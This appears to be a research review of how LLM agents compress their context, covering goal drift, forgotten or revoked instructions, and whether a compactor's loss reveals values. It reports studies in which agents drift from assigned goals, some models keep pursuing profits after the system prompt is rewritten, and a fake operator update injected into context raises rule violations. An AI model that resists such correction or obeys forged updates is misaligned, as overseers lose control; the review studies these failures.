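An agent can also drift from its goal while the goal is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated fund manager. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails that favored the opposite goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, relative to a run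 without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profits, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's one and only goal lowered the scores significantly, so behaviour depended on how strongly the goal was worded as well as on whether it was present. The study also measured drift through inaction, in which an agent returns to its main goal after a temporary one but keeps the stocks it bought for the temporary one.

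Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, although the original goal was still in the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it.

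This suggests that a compactor may need to do more than preserve the goal word for word. If a summary states the goal correctly but also accurately describes twenty steps that departed from it, the agent that reads the summary could depart from the goal too. This is an inference, since these experiments tested inherited histories rather than summaries.

### Goals that the next request doesn't mention

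Some goals are never stated as rules. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions, then much later asks whether to start a new television series. A good answer takes the exam into account, even though the user hasn't asked for any fact to be recalled. The LoCoMo-Plus benchmark contains 401 such questions, which depend on an earlier goal, value, personal state or cause. The researchers removed questions that resembled the earlier remark too closely, so that a search for similar text would not easily find the remark.

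An answer counts as correct if it is consistent with the earlier remark, whatever its wording, so this is close to a test of whether the remark's force was preserved. The judge model agreed with two human annotators at rates of 0.80 and 0.82, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.90.

The best model in the first tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% on these questions and 72% on the factual questions of the original LoCoMo. It had the whole conversation in its context, so compression didn't cause the low score. The model didn't connect the earlier remark with the new request, and a perfect verbatim memory would not have fixed that.

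Later systems scored much higher. *T-Mem* (2026) stores each memory with notes on situations in which it might matter, and reports 74.8%. Without these notes, its score fell to 62.3%. *JustMem* (2026), which separates finding evidence from deciding how closely to read it, reached 62.6%. *Madeleine* (2026) reran T-Mem with its released code and obtained only 51.9% overall and 44% on the questions about goals. *PreCoMem* (2026) scored 22% on the goal questions. Scores vary widely between systems and between two runs of the same system, so I hesitate to name a current best score.

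T-Mem forecasts future queries, which makes sense for implicit goals because these goals come with no rule to copy into a protected list. For example, "The user has an exam" becomes a limit only when someone works out which later requests it affects.

### When an instruction should lapse

Protected instructions can also take up too much space. Forty-seven tokens are trivial beside a 100,000-token history, but a user who works with an agent for months may give hundreds of instructions. At 47 tokens each, 300 instructions would take about 14,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical summary. The list would then need its own compactor and a rule for deciding which instructions matter most.

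Protected instructions can also become outdated. A user who forbids emails to a supplier on Monday may approve one on Wednesday and lift the ban on Friday. If the list only grows, it will contain all three messages, and the agent must work out which applies. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that a model may identify a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the update.

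Many memory systems mark a superseded entry as invalid but don't delete it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. Searches returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the new one, and agents then took the unsafe action. Similarity is a poor way to choose between the two, because an old rule about emails is as relevant to a question about emails as the rule that replaced it. *TEPA* (2026) therefore tracks whether an entry is still valid separately from whether it is relevant. When a new entry contradicts an old one on the same subject, the system moves the old one to an archive, where people can still inspect it.

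An agent can keep pursuing a goal after it has been replaced, even when nothing protects that goal. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be less willing to accept correction (less corrigible). Preserving a goal perfectly makes the agent harder to correct if the goal was a mistake.

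A protected list therefore needs a way to accept genuine changes without accepting fake ones. When Chen added a fake operator update to the recent context, stating that it superseded the protected rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation reduced violations to 10%. However, agents that fully obeyed this label would also ignore a real user who changed their mind in the conversation. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a trusted channel outside the text that the model reads.

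## What working compactors optimize: prompts, proxies and trained rewards

Few working compactors have an explicit loss function. The survey *Token Compression in the AI Agent Lifecycle* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues) defines the field's aim as the highest task utility within a token budget, but no compactor can compute the utility of work that hasn't happened yet. Prompted summarizers rely on a language model to estimate it, fixed rules use whatever signal is available at the time, and trained compactors learn from scores on past tasks. A compactor's effective loss is the distortion measure implied by its choices, whether or not anyone specified it.

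One exception is RECAP, which compares an agent's predictions with and without the full history. *In-Context Learning as Rate–Distortion Optimization* describes another, a method that shortens the worked examples in a prompt while keeping the change in the model's predictions below a set limit. The method works on examples for a known task, however, not on an agent's history.

### What the prompts ask for

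Anthropic's and OpenAI's compaction prompts are both public. *reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction* gives the full prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also describes what summaries keep in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Prompt or guide | To keep | To drop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default prompt | State, next steps, learnings and anything else helpful | Nothing named |
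| OpenAI's prompt for Codex | Progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps, critical data and examples | Nothing named, but the summary should be concise |
| Anthropic's description of Claude Code | Architectural decisions, unresolved bugs, implementation details | Redundant tool outputs and messages |

The default prompt in the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework covers similar topics and adds a task overview. In Anthropic's default prompt, the stated purpose of the summary is continued progress on the task. That objective is close to decision loss for the current task, so it gives little reason to keep prohibitions, because forgetting one seldom slows progress. The Codex prompt explicitly mentions constraints and preferences, whereas Anthropic's default covers them only if the model considers them helpful.

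These lists name kinds of information but give no weights, so they don't determine what to drop when not everything fits. In the accounting example, the prohibition and the invoice number leave only five tokens of the summary for progress, decisions and the next step, all of which the Codex prompt asks for. Words such as "important" and "critical" leave the ranking to the model. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that Codex summarizes relevant information and discards less relevant details, which would describe almost any lossy compressor.

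The model therefore sets the weights by its own judgment of what matters. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that there is "no guarantee" that this judgment matches what the task needs. The uneven loss of rules in the tests by Salle and colleagues showed that it also differs between models.

A custom prompt replaces Anthropic's default, so a developer who copies the sample request for code snippets, variable names and technical decisions loses the default's request for next steps. Anthropic's guide recommends tuning a prompt on complex agent records, first to capture every relevant detail and then to cut superfluous content. In rate-distortion terms, this reduces distortion first and then rate. However, developers can correct only the omissions they notice, and the guide also warns that a detail's importance may become apparent only later.

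The text that introduces a summary can also change its effect. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the introduction that the Hermes agent puts before every summary, which instructs the next model to treat the summary as background instead of active instructions and to respond only to the latest user message. This should stop the agent from repeating finished work. But it could also weaken a standing limit, such as the prohibition on emailing the supplier, by labelling it as background, even when the summary has kept it word for word.

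### Recency, attention and surprise

Rule-based compactors don't need a model's judgement. The simplest rule keeps recent text and deletes the rest, which treats the loss of old text as zero distortion. TanStack's *Compaction*, documentation for a developer library, describes a default that drops the oldest messages and leaves a marker in their place. The accounting agent's prohibition came at the start of its history, so it would be among the first messages deleted.

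Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a milder version that clears only old tool results, oldest first, and replaces each with a placeholder. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses, according to Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers using Claude. The agent still has a record of each call and can usually repeat it. This approach fails when a repeated call would return a different result, for instance if an account balance has changed since the agent read it.

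Kang and colleagues tested a recency rule on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and music. An agent that kept only its last five turns completed 84% of the easy tasks, slightly more than with its full history. It completed only 16% of the hard tasks, compared with 40% with its full history. Age seems to be a reasonable guide to importance in short tasks, but a poor one when later steps depend on early results.

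Other rules use attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the one a language model is generating. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV keep the tokens that have received the most attention and delete the others from the model's internal cache. They rely on the model continuing to use what it has used so far. An invoice number that the agent has read but won't need until it makes a payment may receive little attention before then, so these methods may already have deleted it. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that recall of a single fact collapses once the budget falls below that fact's share of the attention.

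High attention can also be misleading. The first few tokens of a text attract a lot of attention, whatever they contain, because of how the attention calculation works. StreamingLLM, another method that Colaco and Lahjouji discuss, keeps these first tokens and a window of recent ones. This lets a model run indefinitely in constant memory, but the model loses everything in between.

Self-information, −log₂ p, is a third proxy. LLMLingua uses a language model to calculate how predictable each token is, then deletes the most predictable ones on the theory that the reader can restore them. It would therefore delete a fairly predictable "not" before a random code, as counting bits under verbatim fidelity would. The reader can't restore the "not", because nothing in "Do email the supplier" shows that a word is missing.

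Kang and colleagues also tested a version of LLMLingua that kept 30% of the text. Accuracy on search questions hardly changed (0.363 exact match, versus 0.366 with the full history), but task completion on AppWorld fell from 56% to 39%. This version used a separate encoder model to select tokens, so the result is better evidence about deleting individual words than about self-information.

### ACON: learning from failures after compression

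A developer who can't specify a loss function can still observe whether the agent succeeds. ACON, a method from researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, uses such results to rewrite a compaction prompt, which Kang and colleagues call a guideline. It maximizes

E[reward] − λ · E[context cost]

where the cost grows with the number of tokens the agent reads over the whole task. If the distortion is the reward lost, this is the same trade-off as minimizing D + βR. The procedure works as follows:

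1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks twice, with its full history and with a compressed one.
2. The method selects the tasks that succeeded with the full history and failed with the compressed one.
3. For each of these, a language model compares the two contexts and writes feedback on what the compression lost.
4. The model uses the feedback to write five revised guidelines, and the one that performs best on a subset of the training tasks replaces the original.
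5. In an optional second stage, the model examines successful compressed runs, identifies what information the agent used, and revises the guideline to leave out the rest.

The table shows the share of 168 AppWorld tasks completed, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and compactor.

| History | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Last five turns | 84.2% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
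| Turns most similar to the current one | 61.4% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Summary with a general prompt | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 43.5% |
| ACON, first stage | 77.2% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 51.2% |
| ACON, both stages | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 56.5% |

With both stages, ACON completed 95 tasks, one more than the agent with its full history, and its longest context was about a quarter shorter. It completed seven more easy and medium tasks but six fewer hard ones, so the average over tasks improved slightly, although a user with mostly hard tasks would be worse off.

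ACON's advantage over an ordinary prompt was smaller on office tasks, where it completed 71 of 95 after the first stage, compared with 68 for the general prompt. On search questions the general prompt did just as well, and the second stage lowered ACON's exact-match score from 0.373 to 0.335. The paired comparison may also matter less than the design suggests, since using a guideline based only on the failed runs led to just one fewer completed AppWorld task.

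The full history isn't always the best reference, either. A smaller agent based on Qwen3-14B completed 25.6% of AppWorld tasks without compression and 33.9% with ACON. Compression removed text that distracted this model, so the loss relative to the full history was negative.

The objective penalizes every token, so deleting a detail that never affects the reward in training improves the score. The second stage therefore looks for information that successful runs didn't use. This test works especially poorly for prohibitions. If the accounting agent pays an invoice without ever considering emailing the supplier, the ban on emailing will look unused, even though it would have mattered in another run.

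Kang and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate the optimized compactor, and these kept over 95% of its performance. The training minimizes −log p of the larger model's summaries, so it rewards reproducing those summaries word for word. Task success affects the training only through the choice of examples, which all come from tasks where the larger model's summaries led to success.

A guideline is ordinary text, so other researchers can reuse it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* uses two ACON guidelines word for word, while *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) repeats the optimization from a different starting prompt. A copied guideline still reflects the failures that shaped it, which may not be the ones that matter in the new work.

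### Memory as Action: a reward for the final answer

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of its prompt. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, train an agent to edit its own context. At any step it can list past records to delete and write a note to replace them. Each run gets a single reward:

- 1 if another language model judges that the final answer matches the reference answer
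- −0.1 if the context exceeds 20,000 tokens or the run exceeds 40 steps
- 0 otherwise

Compared with success, a wrong answer therefore loses 1 point and a broken limit loses 1.1. Tokens below the limit are free.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, which was reminded to edit its context as the context grew. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on search tasks with at most three questions each, and tested it on tasks with up to eight. The best comparison is Search-R1, an agent that had the same training but couldn't edit its memory.

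| Measure | Search-R1 | Memory as Action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single-question tasks | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| Average accuracy on tasks with two to eight questions | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy on tasks with eight questions | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Average tokens used per task | 193,000 | 82,000 |

Both agents have 14 billion parameters. Memory as Action also beat Qwen3-235B, which is much larger, kept its full history in context and averaged 53.1% on the tasks with several questions. The memory-editing agent already scored 55.3% before reinforcement learning, so imitation accounts for about half of its lead over Search-R1. An agent forced to edit its memory every five turns scored 58.2%, close enough to 59.1% that the benefit of choosing when to edit could be chance.

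These tasks make forgetting unusually safe. The agent has all its questions from the start, so it knows what information it will need and can delete the evidence for each question after answering it. The trained model often did this, removing about two records at a time while researching a question and about six after finishing one. The training tasks end with the final answer, so they don't penalize an agent for deleting sources that a user might later ask about.

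The reward defines loss as failure on the benchmark. Two memories that lead to the same answers get the same reward, even if only one contains a user's prohibition. The agent can therefore discard anything the benchmark never tests without losing reward. While there is room, the reward doesn't favour deleting untested items either, and they may survive because of earlier training. When space runs short, keeping them can only displace information that earns reward.

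An agent can learn to delete even tested information, because every edit in a run gets the same credit. If the agent deletes something useful and succeeds anyway, training reinforces the deletion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may delete information that becomes relevant only later.

A developer can make the loss cover more kinds of failure by testing for them. If the grader for an accounting task also checked the outbox for unauthorized emails, dropping the prohibition from memory would reduce the reward. The size of the reduction would depend on how often the training tasks gave the agent a reason to send one. DeMem depends on its feedback in the same way, since it learns what to keep from reference answers.

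### The compactors compared

The aims and signals in the table come from published descriptions. The effective losses are all inferred from how each compactor works, because a loss function can't be identified from errors alone. The last column shows whether anyone has measured the omissions.

| Compactor | Stated aim | Signal used | Effective loss | What it tends to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted summary | Continue the task | The model's sense of importance | Harm to the current task, as the model judges it | Limits on how to work (measured) |
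| Recency rule | Stay within the window | Age | Loss of recent text only | Early results that later steps need (inferred from measured failures on hard tasks) |
| Attention rule | Keep influential tokens | Attention so far | Loss of text already in use | Facts not needed yet (inferred) |
| Self-information rule | Remove what the reader can guess | Predictability | Bits lost, whatever they are about | Predictable words such as "not" (inferred) |
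| ACON | High reward with fewer tokens | Success and failure in training runs | Failed training tasks, plus a charge for tokens | Details that successful runs didn't use (inferred) |
| Memory as Action | Correct answers within set limits | Reward for the whole run | Wrong final answers and broken limits | Evidence for finished questions (measured) |

The measured result for prompted summaries comes from the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied.

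Real systems often combine several of these. After compaction, Claude Code continues with its summary and the five files it opened most recently, so it selects conversation content by the model's judgement and files by recency. OpenAI's automatic compaction preserves the definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, even after repeated compactions. For the rest of the history, OpenAI says only that the compacted item carries "key prior state and reasoning". That item is encrypted, so outsiders can judge what it lost only from the agent's later behaviour.

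## Whether a loss function shows what an agent values

What an agent does after compaction may also look like evidence of what it values. If the accounting agent keeps every invoice number and loses the ban on emailing the supplier, it is tempting to conclude that payments matter more to it than permission. The argument behind that conclusion has four steps:

1. A memory under a tight budget must accept some errors to avoid others.
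2. Its distortion measure ranks those errors by cost.
3. To rank errors by cost is to rank what matters.
4. The agent later acts on what the memory kept.

If all four hold, the distortion measure carries values into the agent's actions, even if nobody ever stated those values.

In *Optimal forgetting*, Nagy and colleagues come close to endorsing the idea that a loss function shows what matters to an agent. They treat the distortion function as the agent's own judgment of which parts of an experience are relevant. In their account, that judgment comes from a model of the world, so a feature is relevant if the model uses it to explain experience, which may be quite different from the agent valuing it.

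The claims about tight budgets and later action are fairly safe. Rate-distortion theory proves that a small enough budget forces errors. An agent also can't act on a fact that is missing from its context, any archive it searches, and what its model learned in training. The other two claims need more argument.

### Habits that minimize no single loss

A compactor may follow a rule that doesn't reflect how much it values each fact. Suppose its memory has room for only one of two facts, and it keeps an invoice number over a bank account, a bank account over a deadline, and a deadline over an invoice number. If the facts are equally long and equally likely to be needed, no fixed set of penalties explains these choices, because the penalty for losing the invoice number would have to be greater than itself. A rule that keeps the most recent fact produces this pattern if the fact kept from each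 pair came last.

For any table of errors, there is a loss function that fits it. The recency rule, for example, minimizes a loss in which the penalty depends on a fact's position. The claim that an agent minimizes a particular loss therefore becomes testable only if the same loss has to explain behaviour under several conditions. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) makes this point about an agent that can learn about its situation, at a cost, before it chooses. Knowing the agent's learning costs rules out some choices as infeasible, but it yields no other prediction that finite data could contradict. Assuming that the agent has the same utility function in every data set does yield such predictions, and the paper derives equations that the data must satisfy.

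Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, ran a test of this kind on CheXNeXt, a neural network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Only 1.3% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia. The researchers trained the network with three different weights on errors about those cases, 400 times for each weight. Training with a lower weight on pneumonia always gave a lower loss, even when the researchers scored the networks with the higher weight. This could not happen if training found the feasible network with the lowest loss, because no network trained on a different loss could then do better.

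The results fit a model in which the network minimizes its training loss plus a hidden cost of learning. Caplin and colleagues call this a pseudo-cost because it may not correspond to computing time or any other real resource. They claim only that the network behaves as if it weighed such a cost. For compactors trained on rewards, this suggests that a published reward may be only part of the effective loss.

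*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) tests whether image classifiers behave as if they were maximizing a utility minus an information cost. They do only if a certain set of inequalities has a solution, and every solution gives a utility function and an information cost that explain the data equally well. A compactor that passed a similar test would therefore still leave a range of possible loss functions.

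The claim that a compactor ranks errors by how bad they are can be false. It is worth making only when a single loss function also predicts the compactor's errors in conditions that weren't used to fit it, and no compactor has yet passed that test.

### Relevance to a task and valuing

Even if a compactor minimizes a stable loss, the loss function shows at most that a detail is useful for something. An invoice number may have a high weight because the agent needs it to make a payment, but the agent does not value the number itself, and the weight should fall to almost nothing once the agent has paid the invoice. This is an example of what the philosopher Levi Tenen describes as a standard distinction, between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of other things. The loss function also doesn't show what the payment is for, since the number would have the same weight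 whether the agent wanted to help the supplier or defraud it.

A defender of the argument can accept this. The conclusion is that values affect the agent's actions, and instrumental weights still reflect the purpose they serve. If a memory keeps information that speeds up payments and loses information that limits them, the agent will act as though speed mattered more than the limits.

Valuing usually involves more than keeping information. Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats it as an attitude that underlies motivation, emotion and some habits of thought, including a disposition to attend to the valued thing and whatever seems related to it. These dispositions are stable across time and circumstances. What a memory keeps resembles the attention part of this account, but the weights a prompted compactor gives to different information aren't very stable. Rewriting the prompt can change them, and models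 given the same prompt differ widely in how many rules they drop. A ranking that stayed the same across changes of prompt, task and budget would more plausibly reflect what the agent values.

People treat forgetting as a sign of what someone values. Trakas notes in *Mnemonic agency?* that people blame someone who forgets their mother's birthday as though that person could have acted differently. Her examples include a manager choosing whom to promote, who unintentionally forgets the mistakes of the usual male candidate and the accomplishments of women and minorities. This is a good human parallel to the argument, because an unstated preference affects the decision through what the manager remembers. But blame doesn't prove what someone values, since people also forget birthdays when they are exhausted.

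A compactor may also drop something because the reader can easily infer it. For example, a summary may leave out "don't disclose social security numbers" because models already know many general safety norms. Counting errors in what the agent does after reading the summary, instead of omissions from the summary, solves this problem. If the agent still protects the number, it has made no error, and the omission is not evidence of the norm's rank.

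### Whose ranking it is

Even if a loss function reflects a real ranking of what matters, that ranking might not be the agent's own, because developers often build human preferences into the loss on purpose. Caplin (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, gives the example of pneumonia, where a false alarm is an inconvenience but a missed case can be fatal. Developers frequently train diagnostic models with asymmetric losses that reflect how doctors and patients weigh the two errors.

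Beliefs and values can also come from different people. The economist Drèze cites the common view that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utility. Compaction can involve even more parties. The user sets the limits, the developer writes the prompt, and a summarizing model estimates what the task will need. A second model may then act on the summary. In one of the tests of forgotten rules, the same agent broke a rule much more often with a summary by another company's model than with its own. It would be odd to blame the acting model's values for the higher rate, which reflects what the other model left out.

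The best reply is that the argument applies to the whole system. If a secretary decides which letters reach the director, the office's replies follow the secretary's ranking, even if the director would have ranked the letters differently. People dealing with the office need to know about that ranking, whoever made it. Likewise, if an agent deletes a user's files, the user has a complaint about the system, whichever model wrote the summary.

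Knowing the source of the weights is still useful because it determines what to fix. A researcher can find the source by changing one part at a time. If the weights change with the summarizing model but stay the same when a different model acts on the summary, they come from the summarizer. If they change with the wording of the prompt, they come mainly from the developer. Weights that persist through all these changes could come from training that the models share, or from the task itself.

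### Belief or value?

Even if one model did everything, it might still drop a prohibition either because it treats prohibitions as rare or because it treats losing one as a minor error. The first fault requires better information about users, and the second requires different weights.

When a memory has a fixed number of states, its errors can't distinguish these explanations. The best memory minimizes

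Σ p(x) · L(x, x̂)

where x̂ is what the memory returns for the history x. Multiplying the probability of a history by c and dividing its losses by c leaves the product unchanged, so every possible memory has the same expected loss as before and the best one stays the best. (If the new probabilities don't add up to one, rescaling them all multiplies the total by a constant, which doesn't matter.)

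Drèze illustrates the same difficulty with a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is forming. He could cross safely, or a storm could cause minor damage or break the mast. A decision theorist offers him bets on these outcomes, but his answers reveal only the products of his probabilities and utilities. Taking on a volunteer crew would make a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage, and waiting for tomorrow's forecast would change the probability of a storm. Together, these two options are enough to separate probabilities from utilities for three outcomes, though neither is enough alone, and they must change the probabilities without changing how much the sailor cares about each outcome.

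The outputs of trained networks mix belief and value in the same way. Caplin and colleagues found that CheXNeXt's confidence scores shifted with the weights in its loss function. With the strongly unequal weights its developers used, the scores were extremely misleading when read as probabilities of pneumonia.

Charging for mutual information instead of fixing the number of states breaks the symmetry. The quantity to minimize, D + βR, can be written as

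Σ p(x) · E[L(x, x̂) + β log₂(p(x̂|x)/q(x̂))]

where the average E is over what the memory returns for x, and q(x̂) is again how often the memory returns x̂ overall. The probability p(x) now multiplies both the loss and the charge for bits. A rare history contributes little to the expected loss, but describing it accurately also adds little to the average rate. For a given q, the best treatment of a history therefore doesn't depend on how common it is, while it does depend on the loss. Frequency has an effect only through q. Bhui and colleagues give the matching formula for choosing actions, in which reward has a direct effect and frequency matters only through how often the agent takes each action overall.

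For example, suppose the memory only has to record whether the user forbade emails to the supplier, and β is 1. In both rows of the table, each probability times its loss is 1.

| Chance of a prohibition | Loss from forgetting one | Loss from inventing one | Prohibitions the best memory forgets | Permissions it turns into prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 | 6% | 16% |

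A memory with a fixed number of states would treat the two rows identically. Under the mutual information penalty, their error rates differ, which gives some evidence about stakes as distinct from frequency.

Error rates alone don't determine both the loss function and how common each history is. *To Code, or Not to Code* (Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli, 2003) shows that a given pattern of errors is optimal exactly when the distortion measure fits the formula that psychologists use to infer people's losses from their errors. That formula contains q(x̂), which depends on how common each history is, so anyone who assumes different frequencies will calculate a different loss function that fits the same errors perfectly. For example, an analyst who sees the error rates in the second row and knows that β is 1, but assumes that half of users forbid emails, will infer losses of about 3.6 and 2.6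 instead of 5 and 1.25, although the total of 6.25 will be correct.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) found the same confusion in simulations of people aiming at a target. Someone who keeps falling short may expect targets to be closer than they are or may particularly dislike overshooting. Estimates of either factor improved when the researchers fixed the other at its true value. Varying how clearly the simulated person could see the target also helped, because expectations matter more when vision is poor. In a version with a penalty for effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity separated expectations from the penalty better than 90 trials at one level.

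Varying the budget could do the same for a compactor. In the example, one budget gives two error rates but leaves three unknowns: the assumed chance of a prohibition and the two losses measured in units of β. A second budget adds two error rates and only one unknown, the new β. The four error rates are usually enough to determine the four unknowns if the assumed chance and the losses stay the same.

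How well this carries over to a real compactor depends on how the compactor limits or penalizes length. A hard token limit fixes the number of possible summaries, so the original symmetry returns. Penalizing every token, as in ACON, is closer to penalizing mutual information, because a long summary of a rare history adds little to the average length. In either case, if the compactor doesn't see the later query, the rate depends only on the history and the memory. The query's probability and penalty then still appear only as a product, and separating them requires an experiment.

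*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that simplicity alone can't identify what an agent values, at least if the agent may be a poor optimizer. For example, a compactor that perfectly minimizes a loss behaves the same as one that tries to minimize the opposite loss and fails as badly as possible. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but anyone asking what an agent values presumably wants to know its psychology. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which imply the same preferences needn't be psychologically equivalent.

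### A proposed test for a compactor

Bates and colleagues ran two experiments with plants, varying frequency in one and the feature that mattered in the other. The proposed design below applies their approach to a compactor, and the outcomes in the table are predictions.

1. Write many histories for an accounting agent, each containing equal numbers of supplier codes and project codes. All the codes are random and equally long, and they appear in shuffled order, so the compactor can't favour one kind because it is shorter, more recent or easier to guess.
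2. Tell the compactor how often later steps will need each kind and how many points a wrong code loses. In a separate version, let it learn this from practice rounds with feedback.
3. Change the frequencies alone, then the penalties alone, then both in opposite directions so that their products stay equal.
4. Give each summary to the same acting model and count its wrong answers.
5. Repeat with a second budget, a reworded prompt and a different summarizing model.

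Each pair in the table gives the supplier codes first.

| Condition | How often needed | Points lost | Compactor that minimizes expected loss | Compactor that follows frequency only | Compactor with a fixed preference for supplier codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 | Equal errors | Equal errors | Keeps supplier codes |
| Frequency | 80%, 20% | 1, 1 | Keeps supplier codes | Keeps supplier codes | Keeps supplier codes |
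| Stakes | 50%, 50% | 4, 1 | Keeps supplier codes | Equal errors | Keeps supplier codes |
| Opposite changes | 20%, 80% | 4, 1 | Equal errors | Keeps project codes | Keeps supplier codes |

The last row is the most informative because it separates all three compactors. The experiment would need about 300 independent answers for each kind of code in each condition to distinguish a 20% error rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence.

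A compactor that minimized expected loss here would only show that it follows the penalties it is given. To test whether it has weights of its own, the experimenter could replace the codes with prohibitions and file paths of similar length and predictability, and leave the penalties unstated. The experimenter would still state how often later steps need each kind of item, and would adjust those frequencies until the agent made errors about both kinds equally often. If that happened only when later steps needed the paths five times as often as the prohibitions, the compactor would be treating a lost prohibition as about five times as bad as a lost path.

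That figure depends on the compactor using the frequencies it was given. A model might instead rely on an assumption learned in training that prohibitions seldom matter. The frequency condition with random codes offers a partial check, since a compactor that ignores stated frequencies there probably ignores them elsewhere too. The experiment needs to use a single compaction, because repeated compaction changes the information available to the compactor.

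### When earlier memories shape later judgments

A compactor usually bases its judgment of relevance on the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If the first summary left out the user's prohibition, the second compactor can't rank it, so its judgment of relevance partly reflects the loss function of the first compaction.

This effect can be strong, as the yes-or-no memory from the earlier example shows. Suppose 30% of users forbid emails, both kinds of error have a loss of 2, and β is again 1. The best memory then returns a prohibition for only 17% of histories, because the limited rate favours the more common answer. Suppose a second compactor works only from these memories and uses 17% as the true frequency. At any frequency below 20%, the best memory under these losses never returns a prohibition, so the second compaction removes all the remaining prohibitions.

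The losses didn't change, so forgetting a prohibition still counts exactly as much as inventing one, and 30% of users still forbid emails. Yet someone who examined only the final memories would conclude that forgetting a prohibition counts for very little. This is also a problem for the claim that a memory's distortion measure ranks its errors. Each compaction was optimal for the histories it received, but the final memory isn't the best one for the original histories. At the true frequency, the one-step memory has a lower D + βR than a memory that never returns a prohibition.

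People show a milder form of this. Bhui and colleagues describe perseveration, in which people tend to repeat their earlier choices. They note that this can be sensible when circumstances change slowly, because learning about changes takes effort. An agent that has spent a week on payments will probably have more payments to make, so a memory that favours payments may work well, but it will work badly when the user asks about a dispute that an earlier summary dropped.

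The underlying difficulty, according to Nagy and colleagues, is that a learner still working out which features matter needs to be able to reconstruct the original data. The coffee maker who had forgotten the water temperature could not do this. An agent that discovers its task as it goes faces the same difficulty.

Feedback also complicates the philosophical test of stability. A preference that began as an accident of one tight summary could persist through every later compaction and look like a settled disposition. It would be stable over time only because the agent had lost the information that might change it. Svavarsdóttir's account also requires stability across circumstances, and a developer can change the circumstances by restoring the lost text. If the record is still in an archive and fits in the context window, the compactor can write a new summary from it. If a prohibition appears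 in the new summary but not in the agent's current memory, the compactor would have kept the prohibition had it still been in the text being summarized.
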